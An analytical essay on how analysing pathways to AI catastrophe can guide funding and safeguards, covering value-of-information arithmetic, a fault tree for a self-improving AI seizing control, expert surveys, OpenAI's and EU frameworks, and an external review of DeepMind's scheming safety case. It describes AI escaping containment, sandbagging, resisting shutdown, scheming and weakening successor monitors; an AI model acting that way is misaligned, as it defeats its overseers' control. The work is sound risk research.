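The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites work by Schlaifer from 1959 for the simplest version, which measures the gain in money. For a catastrophe we can measure it in risk removed:

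Value of information = average, over the possible findings, of the best result the funder can get after learning the finding − best result the funder can get now

If the same programme comes out best whatever the analyst finds, the funder will pick it with or without the analysis. The two terms are then equal and the information has no value, as when the engineers learned that attacks on the grid are more likely in winter.

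Some choices need no analysis. A summary of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of turning off the lights when leaving a room. Numbers matter more when someone has to weigh trade-offs or divide scarce resources.

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applied the idea to research on global catastrophic risks, using asteroids and similar objects as the example. He measured value by how cheaply a funder can reduce the risk, which avoids putting a price on human life. Research never gives perfect information, but Barrett thinks imperfect information could still be quite valuable.

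### One budget and three programmes

An invented example shows how a very incomplete list can still be useful. Suppose the total risk of an AI catastrophe is 10 points. Analysts have listed two pathways, A and B, which carry 4 points between them. The other 6 points are unlisted risk. A funder can afford one of three programmes:

- a specific programme that halves the risk from A
- a specific programme that halves the risk from B
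- a general programme that removes a tenth of all the risk, listed or not, for example by stockpiling food and medicine

As far as anyone knows, A and B carry 2 points each. Every programme, specific or general, would then remove 1 point, so the funder has no reason to prefer one over another.

Now suppose that one pathway carries 3.5 points and the other 0.5, but the funder doesn't know which is which. The average is 2, which fits the original estimate. If analysis identifies the larger pathway, the funder can choose the right specific programme and remove 1.75 points. The value of the information is 1.75 − 1 = 0.75 points.

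With the analysis, the same budget removes 75% more risk, even though the analysts have not predicted a catastrophe and know no more about the 6 unlisted points than before. If a programme's effect shrinks in proportion to its funding, the funder could spend up to 43% of the budget on the analysis and still remove more risk than without it.

### How much of the risk the list must cover

The result depends on the listed share. Suppose A and B together carry L of the 10 points, and the larger of them still carries seven eighths of that. The right specific programme removes half of the larger pathway:

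1/2 × 7/8 × L = 0.4375 × L

The general programme always removes 1 point, so the specific one is better only if L is more than 1 / 0.4375, or about 2.3 points. If the listed share is below about 23% of the total, the general programme is better whatever the analysis finds, so the analysis is worth nothing to this funder.

| Listed share | Points removed without analysis | Points removed with analysis | Value of the analysis |
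|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| 40% | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 2.63 | 1.13 |
| 80% | 2.00 | 3.50 | 1.50 |

In the lower half of this table, where the list covers at least 40% of the risk, the value of analysis is proportional to the share covered. Below 40%, the value falls faster than the share and reaches zero well before the share does. So an incomplete list can be worthless, as the strongest critics claim, but only if it is very incomplete or the general programme is very good.

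The 23% threshold depends on the made-up numbers used to calculate it. It drops to about 11% if the general programme removes a twentieth of the risk instead of a tenth, and rises to about 46% if the programme removes a fifth. A funder therefore needs to know both how well the general programme works and how large the listed pathways are.

The example also assumes that the funder knows the total. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Value of information*, a graduate student in operations research pointed out that decision analysis tends to assume a "small world", in which the model is complete and unbiased. He thought that choosing a career is more like a search, because specifying the options is probably harder than picking one. AI risk has the same difficulty, since any figure for the unlisted share is a judgement. A funder who can't say whether that share is 40% or 80% may prefer a programme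 that does reasonably well in both cases, which is the idea behind robust decision making.

### When the analysis is wrong

So far the analysts have always named the right pathway. Suppose instead that they name it with probability q, and that the funder believes them. If they are right, the programme removes 1.75 points. If they are wrong, it halves the smaller pathway and removes only 0.25. The expected removal is:

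1.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 1.5q

At q = 0.5, the expected removal is 1 point, the same as drawing lots. Below 0.5, the funder would do better without the analysis. If the analysts are right only 30% of the time, for example, the expected removal falls to 0.7 points.

The harm comes from trust that the analysts haven't earned. A funder who knew the analysts were right 30% of the time could do the opposite of their advice and be right 70% of the time. Information never has a negative expected value for someone who correctly judges how reliable its source is, because they can always ignore it. But nobody has a track record for estimating q for AI catastrophes, and a confident, well-written report may look more reliable than it is.

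Analysts also have to be more accurate when the list is short. If the listed share is 30%, the same calculation gives 0.19 + 1.125q, so the analysts must be right at least 72% of the time for their advice to beat the general programme.

A capable adversary can also reduce the benefit of a specific programme by switching to other pathways. If 43% of the risk that the programme removes returns this way, its benefit falls from 1.75 points to 1, and it no longer has an advantage over the general programme.

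### Steps that several pathways share

The funder in the example had to find out which pathway was larger, but that may not always be necessary. Suppose A and B both require an AI agent to obtain its own weights, and a programme can halve the chance of that happening. The programme removes 2 points whichever pathway is larger, which is more than the 1.75 points from choosing correctly between A and B.

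The programme may remove more risk than this, because unlisted pathways can depend on the same step. If a third of the unlisted risk also depends on stolen weights, the programme removes another point.

Engineers can look for such steps systematically with a fault tree. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, a fault tree identifies the critical failure pathways, called minimal cut sets. Each is a combination of events that is enough to cause the failure, but would not be if any one were missing. The tree for the invented blackout has two, one for each kind of attack, and both include reaching the controls and causing the outage. The grid operator can see this without estimating any probabilities or knowing whether an attack will come or who would order it. Probabilities matter later, when the operator decides whether to spend money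 on a safer control network or on something else.

### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a tree of this kind for one class of catastrophe, in which a self-improving AI system seizes control from humanity. Six conditions must all hold:

1. It is possible for an AI system to become superintelligent by improving itself.
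2. People build a "seed AI", a system able to start that process.
3. Containment fails, so that the resulting superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
4. Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
5. The AI system doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

If any one of these is missing, the catastrophe in the model does not happen. Further down, the tree has more alternatives. For instance, a seed AI might be a copy of a human brain or a new design, such as a system that is below human level at most things but very good at AI research. Regulators who stopped every brain-copying project would leave the other branches open. Containment, if it worked, would apply to every branch, including those that Barrett and Baum label "other".

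They then attached five interventions to the steps that each could influence.

| Intervention | Steps it acts on in the model |
|---|---|
| Boards that review risky research | Building each kind of seed AI; building a superintelligence without containment |
| Enhancing human abilities | Slow self-improvement, while people can still keep up |
| Confining the AI system | Its escape from containment |
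| Using other AI systems to restrain it | Its escape from containment |
| Encouraging safety research | Human attempts to make its goals safe |

All five interventions act on the second, third and fourth conditions. None affects whether superintelligence is possible, whether it would reform itself or whether anyone could deter it. Barrett and Baum say their list is not exhaustive, but a funder can at least use a gap like this to see where nobody has proposed anything.

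The tree also shows how an intervention's effectiveness depends on circumstances. Enhanced humans might keep up with an AI system that improves slowly, but a fast takeoff would by definition leave them behind. In that case developers would have to build safety into the seed AI, because nobody could adjust it afterwards.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought most of the figures were too uncertain. They also could not settle one part of the tree's structure. Designers might give a seed AI safe goals, goals that stay the same as it improves, openness to correction during that process, or some other protection. The tree has a gate marked "AND/OR?" because it is unclear whether one of these protections would be enough or all of them are necessary.

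That question mark could matter more than any of the missing probabilities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the four protections independently works 70% of the time. If one is enough, all four have to fail, so the chance of failure is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or just under 1%. If all four are necessary, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 76%. Researchers could sensibly concentrate on the protection that looks most promising in the first case, but in the second, neglecting any one would waste the work on the rest. Barrett and Baum name this as a key uncertainty and say that research to reduce it would be valuable, which they could say without knowing which pathway, if any, will occur.

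The six conditions are necessary only for the kind of catastrophe in the model. Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) gives four example scenarios built from different combinations of the same components, none of which appears in all four. An AI system escapes in only two of the scenarios, so preventing escapes would help with half of them.

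Shared steps may be easier to find near the end of a pathway, where the harm occurs. Sotala notes that the skill an AI system would need to cause a disastrous plague depends on the world's defences against plagues. A reader concluded that reducing humanity's general vulnerabilities could also help against AI, since a hostile AI system might use other dangers as tools. Better defences against disease would work the same way whether the outbreak came from an AI system, a terrorist or an animal. The reader was unsure how much this should raise the value of such work. That would depend on how much of the AI risk involves disease.

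Trees like Barrett and Baum's have not yet made these choices easy. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, written ten years later, describes research that tries to turn abstract concerns about AI catastrophe into structured accounts of actors, capabilities and pathways. It concludes that these accounts are hard to use directly to prioritise safeguards or compare policies.

### Which answers would change people's minds

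The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find the questions about AI that are most worth answering. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record on short-term predictions. Each interview took about an hour.

The interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the researchers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. They then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an earlier date and that would greatly raise their estimate. They picked the best one, said what their new estimate would be if it happened, and usually did the same for two later dates. Interviewees could win $1,000 for producing one of the most valuable questions.

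The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with clear rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The same superforecasters were asked to spend about 20 minutes on each question in a smaller set. Eleven experts also answered three or six questions each from that smaller set.

The score for a question is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that they expect the answer to remove:

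Score = (uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the answer) / uncertainty now

Uncertainty here means entropy, which for a probability p is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). It is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Suppose someone's estimate is 10%, and it would rise to 15% if a certain event happened and fall to 5% if it didn't. If the event has a 50% chance of happening, the question of whether it will happen scores about 4.5%. A question about an event that would change the estimate a lot but almost certainly won't happen gets a low score.

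For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from public forecasting websites. Nine of 13 questions from the interviews scored higher than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For later dates they were 11 times as informative, but the difference was not significant.

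The two groups of forecasters found different events informative.

| Event | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI systems cause over a million unintended deaths and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems cut off many people from their money, votes, freedom of movement, internet, homes or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
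| By 2030, experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, investment in AI is high, aligning it looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both generally capable and apparently aligned | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The superforecasters, whose average estimate of extinction risk was 0.25%, mostly wanted to see concrete harm. The experts, who averaged 16.8%, cared more about whether anyone had solved alignment. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which covers a related project by the same institute, reports much the same division. Its sceptics were unmoved by theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds.

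These scores are fragile. One superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.55%. That forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. No difference between individual questions' average scores was statistically significant. The researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts and funders, and McCaslin and colleagues caution against putting much weight on the ratings.

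These scores have a more basic problem as a guide to allocating money. McCaslin and colleagues' "value of information" measures how much a finding is expected to change beliefs about extinction, but a funder needs to know how much it is expected to improve a decision. In the example with three programmes, finding out which pathway carries 3.5 points leaves the total at 10. If the catastrophe were extinction, that finding would score zero, although it is worth 0.75 points of risk reduction to the funder. A finding that every pathway is twice as dangerous as previously thought would score highly but leave the three programmes in the same order.

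The larger total might well change another decision, such as whether to build the system. So the trees are useful for choices that depend on the size of the risk, and for finding out what would bring sceptics and worried experts closer together. To help choose between safeguards, the interviewers could also ask what the person would do differently if each event happened.

### What researchers' disagreement implies

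In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked specialists which pathways they considered most likely. Their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They were to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among five scenarios and "other":

- a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world
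- many AI systems learn in training to seek influence, and humans eventually lose theirs
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about
- AI developments make a war between humans catastrophic
- someone deliberately misuses AI

The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. But hardly any respondents thought the scenarios were equally likely. 89% gave at least two of the options 10% or less, and every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

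Clarke and his co-authors took this disagreement as a reason to explore the scenarios in more detail. They acknowledged that persistent disagreement might be a sign that progress is hard, but thought few people had yet tried. Disagreement makes information more valuable if research can settle it, because the field would then move its effort to wherever the risk turned out to be. If research can't settle it, more analysis will mostly prolong the argument.

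While researchers don't know which pathway is riskier, there is a case for spreading their work across several, but a clear finding can justify concentrating it. Suppose that ten researchers can remove a fifth of the risk from a pathway, and that ten more can remove only a further tenth of the original risk, because the first ten have done the easy part. With 20 researchers and two pathways of 2 points each, splitting them evenly removes 0.8 points and putting them all on one pathway removes 0.6. If they learn that one pathway carries 3.5 points and the other 0.5, an even split still removes 0.8, but putting everyone on the larger one removes 1.05.

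Likelihood is only part of what a funder needs to know, though. A very likely scenario might be almost impossible to prevent, and a fairly unlikely one might be cheap to stop, so an even split of probability across scenarios doesn't justify splitting money evenly among them. When a reader complained that the survey gave no guidance on what to do, one of its authors replied that it was never meant to cover interventions.

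The data are also old and sparse. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which surveyed a wider group of AI experts, still noted a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. Clarke's respondents mostly worked at AI safety or governance organisations. Since entering the field, 69% of them had lowered their estimate for the single hostile system, so their views could easily have changed again by now.

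### Pathways that are easy to describe

One objection to almost everything above is that analysts study the pathways that are easiest to describe, so money goes to those pathways whether or not they are the most dangerous.

There is some evidence that this happens. In Clarke's survey, the scenario of a single hostile system had about the same median probability as the others but had received far more scrutiny. Most of the scenarios that respondents described under "other" had no public write-up. McCaslin and colleagues noticed that their interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events over more likely but less dramatic ones, and suspected that their interview technique had encouraged this. On the forecasting websites, 48% of the AI questions concerned the acceleration of AI and only 7% concerned the harm it might do. In the interviews, the shares were 36% and 20%.

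Martin had access to everything that respondents to Clarke's survey wrote under "other" and drew on it in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*. The respondents described failures among interacting automated systems, unexpected effects of automating infrastructure, and a slow erosion of values and institutions. Martin put many of these into a category called "decay" and wrote a story for each kind, which is a good way to correct the imbalance.

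But Martin's ratings partly bring it back. He rates decay as highly plausible but only moderate to low in severity, because without an identifiable failure mode there is "no obvious path to existential catastrophe". He considers war the biggest threat, partly because its pathways are clear. He has other reasons, including the long history of new weapons in war, and he says that his initial scores are intuitive. Still, a society that slowly loses the ability to govern itself may have no single moment of failure to identify, and rating decay as less severe for that reason treats the difficulty of describing how it would lead to catastrophe as evidence that the danger is small.

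If competent people have looked hard for a way that a danger could become a catastrophe and failed to find one, as the RAND team largely did with nuclear weapons, that should lower everyone's estimate of the risk. But the lack of a clear pathway is very weak evidence if hardly anyone has looked. Martin calls this part of the subject under-examined.

In the example with two pathways, suppose A is easy to describe, B is hard to describe, and the bias leads analysts always to name A as the larger. If ease of description is unrelated to size, they will be right half the time, so the funder will choose as well as it would at random, but will have paid for the report. The analysis makes the funder's choices worse than random only if the pathways that are hard to describe tend to be larger.

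The opposite seems more likely for misuse, since a criminal has to be able to describe a plan in order to carry it out. The objection is much stronger for slow social decline, or for a superintelligence with methods of its own. A funder could allow for this by giving some money to people who study the vague dangers, and by asking analysts how long they looked for a mechanism before they gave a danger a low score.

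## How do AI developers and regulators use pathways?

AI developers have a practical reason to prefer pathways that are easy to describe. They must turn each pathway into a rule about when they may release a model, which they do by working backwards from a harm to something they can test.

### From a harm to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, shows the whole chain for biological weapons:

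1. The harm is an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI calls this "severe harm".
2. The causal steps run in five stages from someone's first idea for a weapon to its release.
3. The capability is giving a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide.
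4. The test is a set of evaluations, written by experts, that covers all five stages.
5. The threshold is called High. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached it. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence, and can ask for a deeper study.
6. The safeguards are security controls on the model and protections against misuse, such as refusing harmful requests and monitoring users. OpenAI has to have them working before it releases the model.

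A higher threshold, called Critical, applies to a model that could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous threat, or could carry out the whole process without human help. If a model reaches it, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

This rule applies whoever the attacker is and whichever known threat they choose, so it depends on a threat model and doesn't require anyone to predict a specific scenario. But the test measures only a proxy, so a model might answer the experts' questions well and still be little use to a novice in a laboratory. OpenAI also treats any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. And a low score gives no evidence about any route to the harm that the analysts missed.

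The last link also leaves room for judgement, because the advisory group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It would have to admit publicly that it had done so, remain more protective than the other company, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

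On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. By 1 September, further tests had convinced the company that Astra met the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

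OpenAI had therefore defined this danger more than a year before it had a model that posed it, and it acted on the definition while still unsure. It was slower with the safeguards. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level, but the rewrite was still in progress in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The same article reported that many Astra-related workloads were on hold until they met a tougher security standard. The new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

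### How a risk gets onto the list

OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm
- measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm
- severe: a plausible threat model leads to harm on the scale defined above
- net new: nobody could cause the harm in that way, at that scale or for that cost with the tools of 2021
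- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it

OpenAI says that Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which maps causal pathways to catastrophic outcomes, partly informed these criteria. Three areas currently meet them: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research.

Under the first criterion, a policy covers a danger only if someone has identified a pathway to it, which is reasonable because the policy has to produce a test. But the second criterion can exclude a danger for reasons unrelated to its size. For example, a slow decline in a society's ability to govern itself might be catastrophic, yet nobody has a test that shows whether a new model would cause it.

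OpenAI has a second list, called Research Categories, for some dangers that don't qualify for its main list. It includes sandbagging, where a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real use, and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. The company promises to develop threat models and tests for these. This is a sensible way to treat dangers that someone has named but can't yet measure. It doesn't help much with dangers nobody has named, although OpenAI says it will update the main list periodically and when it learns something significant.

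The first version of the framework tracked persuasion, but the 2025 version left it off both lists because it didn't fit the criteria and, in OpenAI's view, many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that the need for a wider response doesn't excuse the company from tracking the risk, and that persuasion should at least have become a Research Category. The critique has the better argument, because Research Categories were meant for risks that lack good tests, and OpenAI included nuclear weapons even though nobody can fully study them without access to classified information.

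### What regulators require

A similar risk has since returned to OpenAI's documents through the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires risk scenarios from the developers that sign it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that the Code defines risk modelling as a structured way of specifying the pathways through which a risk from a model might materialise. The Code names four such risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

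In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how its practices fit the Code and California's law on frontier AI. It has risk tiers for the same four subjects, including manipulation. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach, but the company had to address manipulation, which its own criteria had excluded, because it was on the regulators' list. This is a good argument for having more than one organisation decide which subjects to cover.

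The Code's list of four risks could also be incomplete. According to Chin, the Code describes features that should inform the choice of risks, such as how fast a harm would unfold and how hard it would be to reverse. A developer can use these features to judge a risk outside the four, but only once someone has thought of it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains the legal force of these documents. Signing the Code is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own. What counts as a violation is still unclear. If a company describes its pathways and thresholds vaguely, it will be harder to show that it broke its own rules, so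 the fine could discourage companies from including the detail that makes a framework useful.

### A pathway without a usable threshold

OpenAI's chain works when a company can identify a dangerous capability and hold back a model that has it. Chin uses a broader method that also covers pathways where this is impossible.

Chin classifies six kinds of catastrophe on seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether it comes from one AI system or from many interacting. Chin then names a hazard, an event and a consequence, and draws a flowchart of one scenario that connects them. Finally, Chin looks for points in the flowchart where someone could intervene, and compares the scenario with a historical event.

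For a gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI systems that are good at many tasks. The event is that they displace human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. In the flowchart, AI spreads through the economy until people can't find paid work and can't afford what they need to survive.

A capability threshold would be of little use here, because the hazard comes from AI systems that are good at many tasks, which is what customers want. A rule against such systems would ban most of the industry. Chin therefore places most of the safeguards later in the pathway, in how society adopts AI and in ensuring that people's basic needs are met. Governments can do much more about these than a developer can, so a developer's framework is the wrong place to look for them.

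Chin uses the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a historical comparison. One large sell order set off selling by automated trading programs, and American share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded in less than half an hour. The move to automated trading had taken years, so the crash shows that gradual adoption can end in a sudden failure. It is a weaker guide to gradual loss of control, as Chin partly concedes, because nobody lost their life or autonomy and the market recovered almost at once.

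Each flowchart covers only one scenario, and Chin gives no probabilities or severities for any of them. The flowcharts help to identify who could act and at which step, but a government could not use them to decide which safeguard to fund first.

### How twelve companies look for unlisted risks

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

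One part of the score covers risk identification, which includes classifying known risks, searching for unknown ones and modelling how a risk could lead to harm. The median score for this part was 16%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 47%, so most companies could improve considerably by adopting practices already in use.

Most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They focused on predefined categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and set out no process for noticing new threats. All twelve also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without that definition, nobody can tell whether a company's risk thresholds are in the right place.

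These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The evaluators acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, and one of them, Siméon Campos, led the earlier paper that the benchmark comes from. The low scores partly reflect how young AI risk management is compared with aviation safety. That is a weaker excuse for the near-zero scores on unknown risks, since a company can commit to open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour without a fixed list, well before the field has mature standards.

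### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The company argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had at least a basic awareness of its own situation. Tests suggested that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two.

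Stephen Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) checked this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. The closest precedent they knew of was when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. The six reviewers got much less help from DeepMind than METR got from Anthropic. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

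Before the reviewers could draw up pathways, they had to fill several gaps in the safety case. It did not define severe harm, so they defined it as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties. The safety case covered "internal deployment" without explaining whether that meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. It also lacked a full description of the system, so the reviewers made their own, with eleven components, including the model's memory, its tools, the software that monitors it and the people who approve its work. DeepMind's tests covered only one of the eleven, the language model itself.

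The reviewers then brainstormed pathways as a group and worked out four in detail. In the first two below, something weakens the company's defences, and a later model causes the harm. In the other two, a model causes harm directly.

| Pathway | Needs a misaligned model? | Needs exceptional stealth? | Plausibility, according to the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model weakens the safety systems that will check its successors | yes | no | low to moderate, but rising |
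| Staff rely on AI until they no longer understand or oversee the work | no | no | high without strong oversight |
| A model deliberately causes severe harm | yes | less than DeepMind assumed | low to medium–high, depending on the harm |
| An employee's mistake lets a model cause severe harm | not necessarily | no | moderate without extra defences |

DeepMind had considered three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. All three involve a model that schemes, whereas two of the reviewers' four pathways can occur without one. The reviewers also thought that DeepMind had overestimated how much situational awareness and stealth a scheming model needs to cause harm. A deployed model may need less awareness of its own because its instructions and stored notes can tell it about its situation. It may need less stealth because a series of actions can be harmful even if each one looks innocent.

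### Why ordinary unreliability mattered

In one of the reviewers' examples, an engineer uses an AI coding assistant to change the settings of a cloud service. The change passes the automatic checks, and a colleague approves it without noticing that it makes a failure more likely. Later, an ordinary variation in demand sets off a breakdown that spreads to airlines, hospitals and payment companies.

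The assistant in this story made a bad change, and the people around it missed the mistake. This could happen without the assistant wanting or hiding anything. A model could pass all of DeepMind's tests for stealth and awareness and still cause this outage, because the tests measure abilities that the pathway doesn't require.

Stephen Barrett and colleagues give two real examples, neither of which involved a scheming AI system. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. These cases are also evidence against a premise of the safety case, that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had used that premise to argue that an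 AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm.

The CrowdStrike example is much stronger than the Knight Capital one. The reviewers put losses from the CrowdStrike failure at $2 billion or more in Britain alone, although the headline of the article they cite gives the figure as "up to" £2.3 billion. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Neither event would count as severe under OpenAI's definition, which starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. So whether ordinary unreliability belongs in a safety case depends heavily on the developer's threshold for severe harm, and DeepMind had not set one.

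The safety case's main claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which covers more than scheming. If the claim were limited to scheming, DeepMind could fairly reply that the case doesn't have to cover accidents. The reviewers recommend either narrowing the claim or adding arguments about the other pathways. They also could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. The omission is much more serious if the company relied on the case to deploy the model.

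The review has its own weaknesses. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias, and their plausibility ratings are judgements not backed by numbers. They recommend writing down one's own pathways before looking at the developer's analysis, but everyone on the team had read DeepMind's case before brainstorming. The fault-tree experiments suggest that this would have made missing branches harder to notice. The team still found two, so a team that had not read the case first might well have found more.

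### False assurance

An incomplete list can make people less safe if they treat it as complete. In the earlier example, listed pathways account for 4 of the 10 points of risk and unlisted ones for 6. If safeguards remove the listed risk entirely, the total falls to 6. But suppose the managers feel reassured and give the model to twice as many teams. If the unlisted risk grows in proportion to use, it rises to 12 points, which is more than the original total. Under the same assumption, any expansion of more than two thirds would leave the company with more risk than it had before the safeguards.

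Nobody has shown that a safety framework has had this effect, but the conditions for it exist. A company with no process for finding unknown risks can pass every test on its list without learning which risks the list omits. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic finds the 2025 version better organised than the first but complains that its sections on safeguards don't state how much assurance the safeguards must provide. A reader can see that a threshold has a matching safeguard without learning how likely that safeguard is to work.

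A correct result can also go out of date. Stephen Barrett and colleagues point out that a model is more useful when it is aware of its situation, so developers will try to increase this awareness even though the safety case relies on the model lacking it. DeepMind expected its case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not tie that limit to any measurable sign that the case had expired.

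Developers can reduce the danger of an incomplete list by stating next to each result which pathways the test covers, which it leaves out and what change would make the result invalid. The reviewers praised DeepMind's safety case for Gemini as unusually explicit, and they could find its missing pathways only because the company had written its argument down. Developers can also use safeguards that don't depend on one pathway. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers of such safeguards, including isolating models during research and monitoring them during internal use.

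### Details that could help an attacker

Publishing some pathways creates an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. A detailed account of how someone could cause mass harm might save an attacker some work, and a precise description of a safeguard might show them what to avoid.

Developers already withhold some of their analysis. OpenAI says that it may redact or summarise its published results to protect safety or its intellectual property. For nuclear risks, it plans to consult the American government on how to handle classified information. When something is missing, outsiders can't tell which of these reasons explains it, or whether the company did the analysis at all. The reviewers who looked for DeepMind's hazard analysis had no access to one and did not know whether it existed.

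Secrecy can increase false assurance. Stephen Barrett and colleagues suggest a compromise called controlled disclosure. The developer states publicly that further evidence exists and explains its role in the argument, then shows it to trusted outside reviewers under restricted access. The public still has to trust the reviewers, but no longer has to rely only on a company that wants to release its product.

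How much developers publish should also depend on the pathway. Publishing is most dangerous for misuse, because attackers could use a list of steps as instructions. It is much less dangerous for ordinary unreliability, because an attacker would learn very little from an account of how a tired engineer approved a bad update, while other companies could learn to avoid the same mistake. Developers could publish in full most of their analysis of accidents and over-reliance, the two subjects the reviewers found missing from DeepMind's case.

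## How well have earlier pathway analyses foreseen events?

Anyone can compare a published pathway with later events, but the comparison is easy to get wrong because most events resemble something somebody once wrote down. Suppose an AI agent blacks out a region in 2031 after getting in through a contractor's laptop. The invented Ohio scenario's author could claim to have foreseen it, and a critic could reply that the scenario had the wrong year, state and point of entry.

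### What counts as foreseeing an event

A fair comparison has to establish:

- what exactly the author wrote before the event
- whether it matches the event in the kind of harm, the mechanism or the setting
- what probability the author gave it
- how many other predictions failed, including other people's

The Ohio author got the kind of harm right, the mechanism mostly right and the setting wrong.

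Forecasters can be compared if they give probabilities, but those who give none are hard to score whether or not the event happens. If one analyst gave an event a 30% chance and another gave it 3%, the event happening would favour the first analyst by a factor of ten. The event not happening would favour the second, but only by a factor of about 1.4 (97% against 70%).

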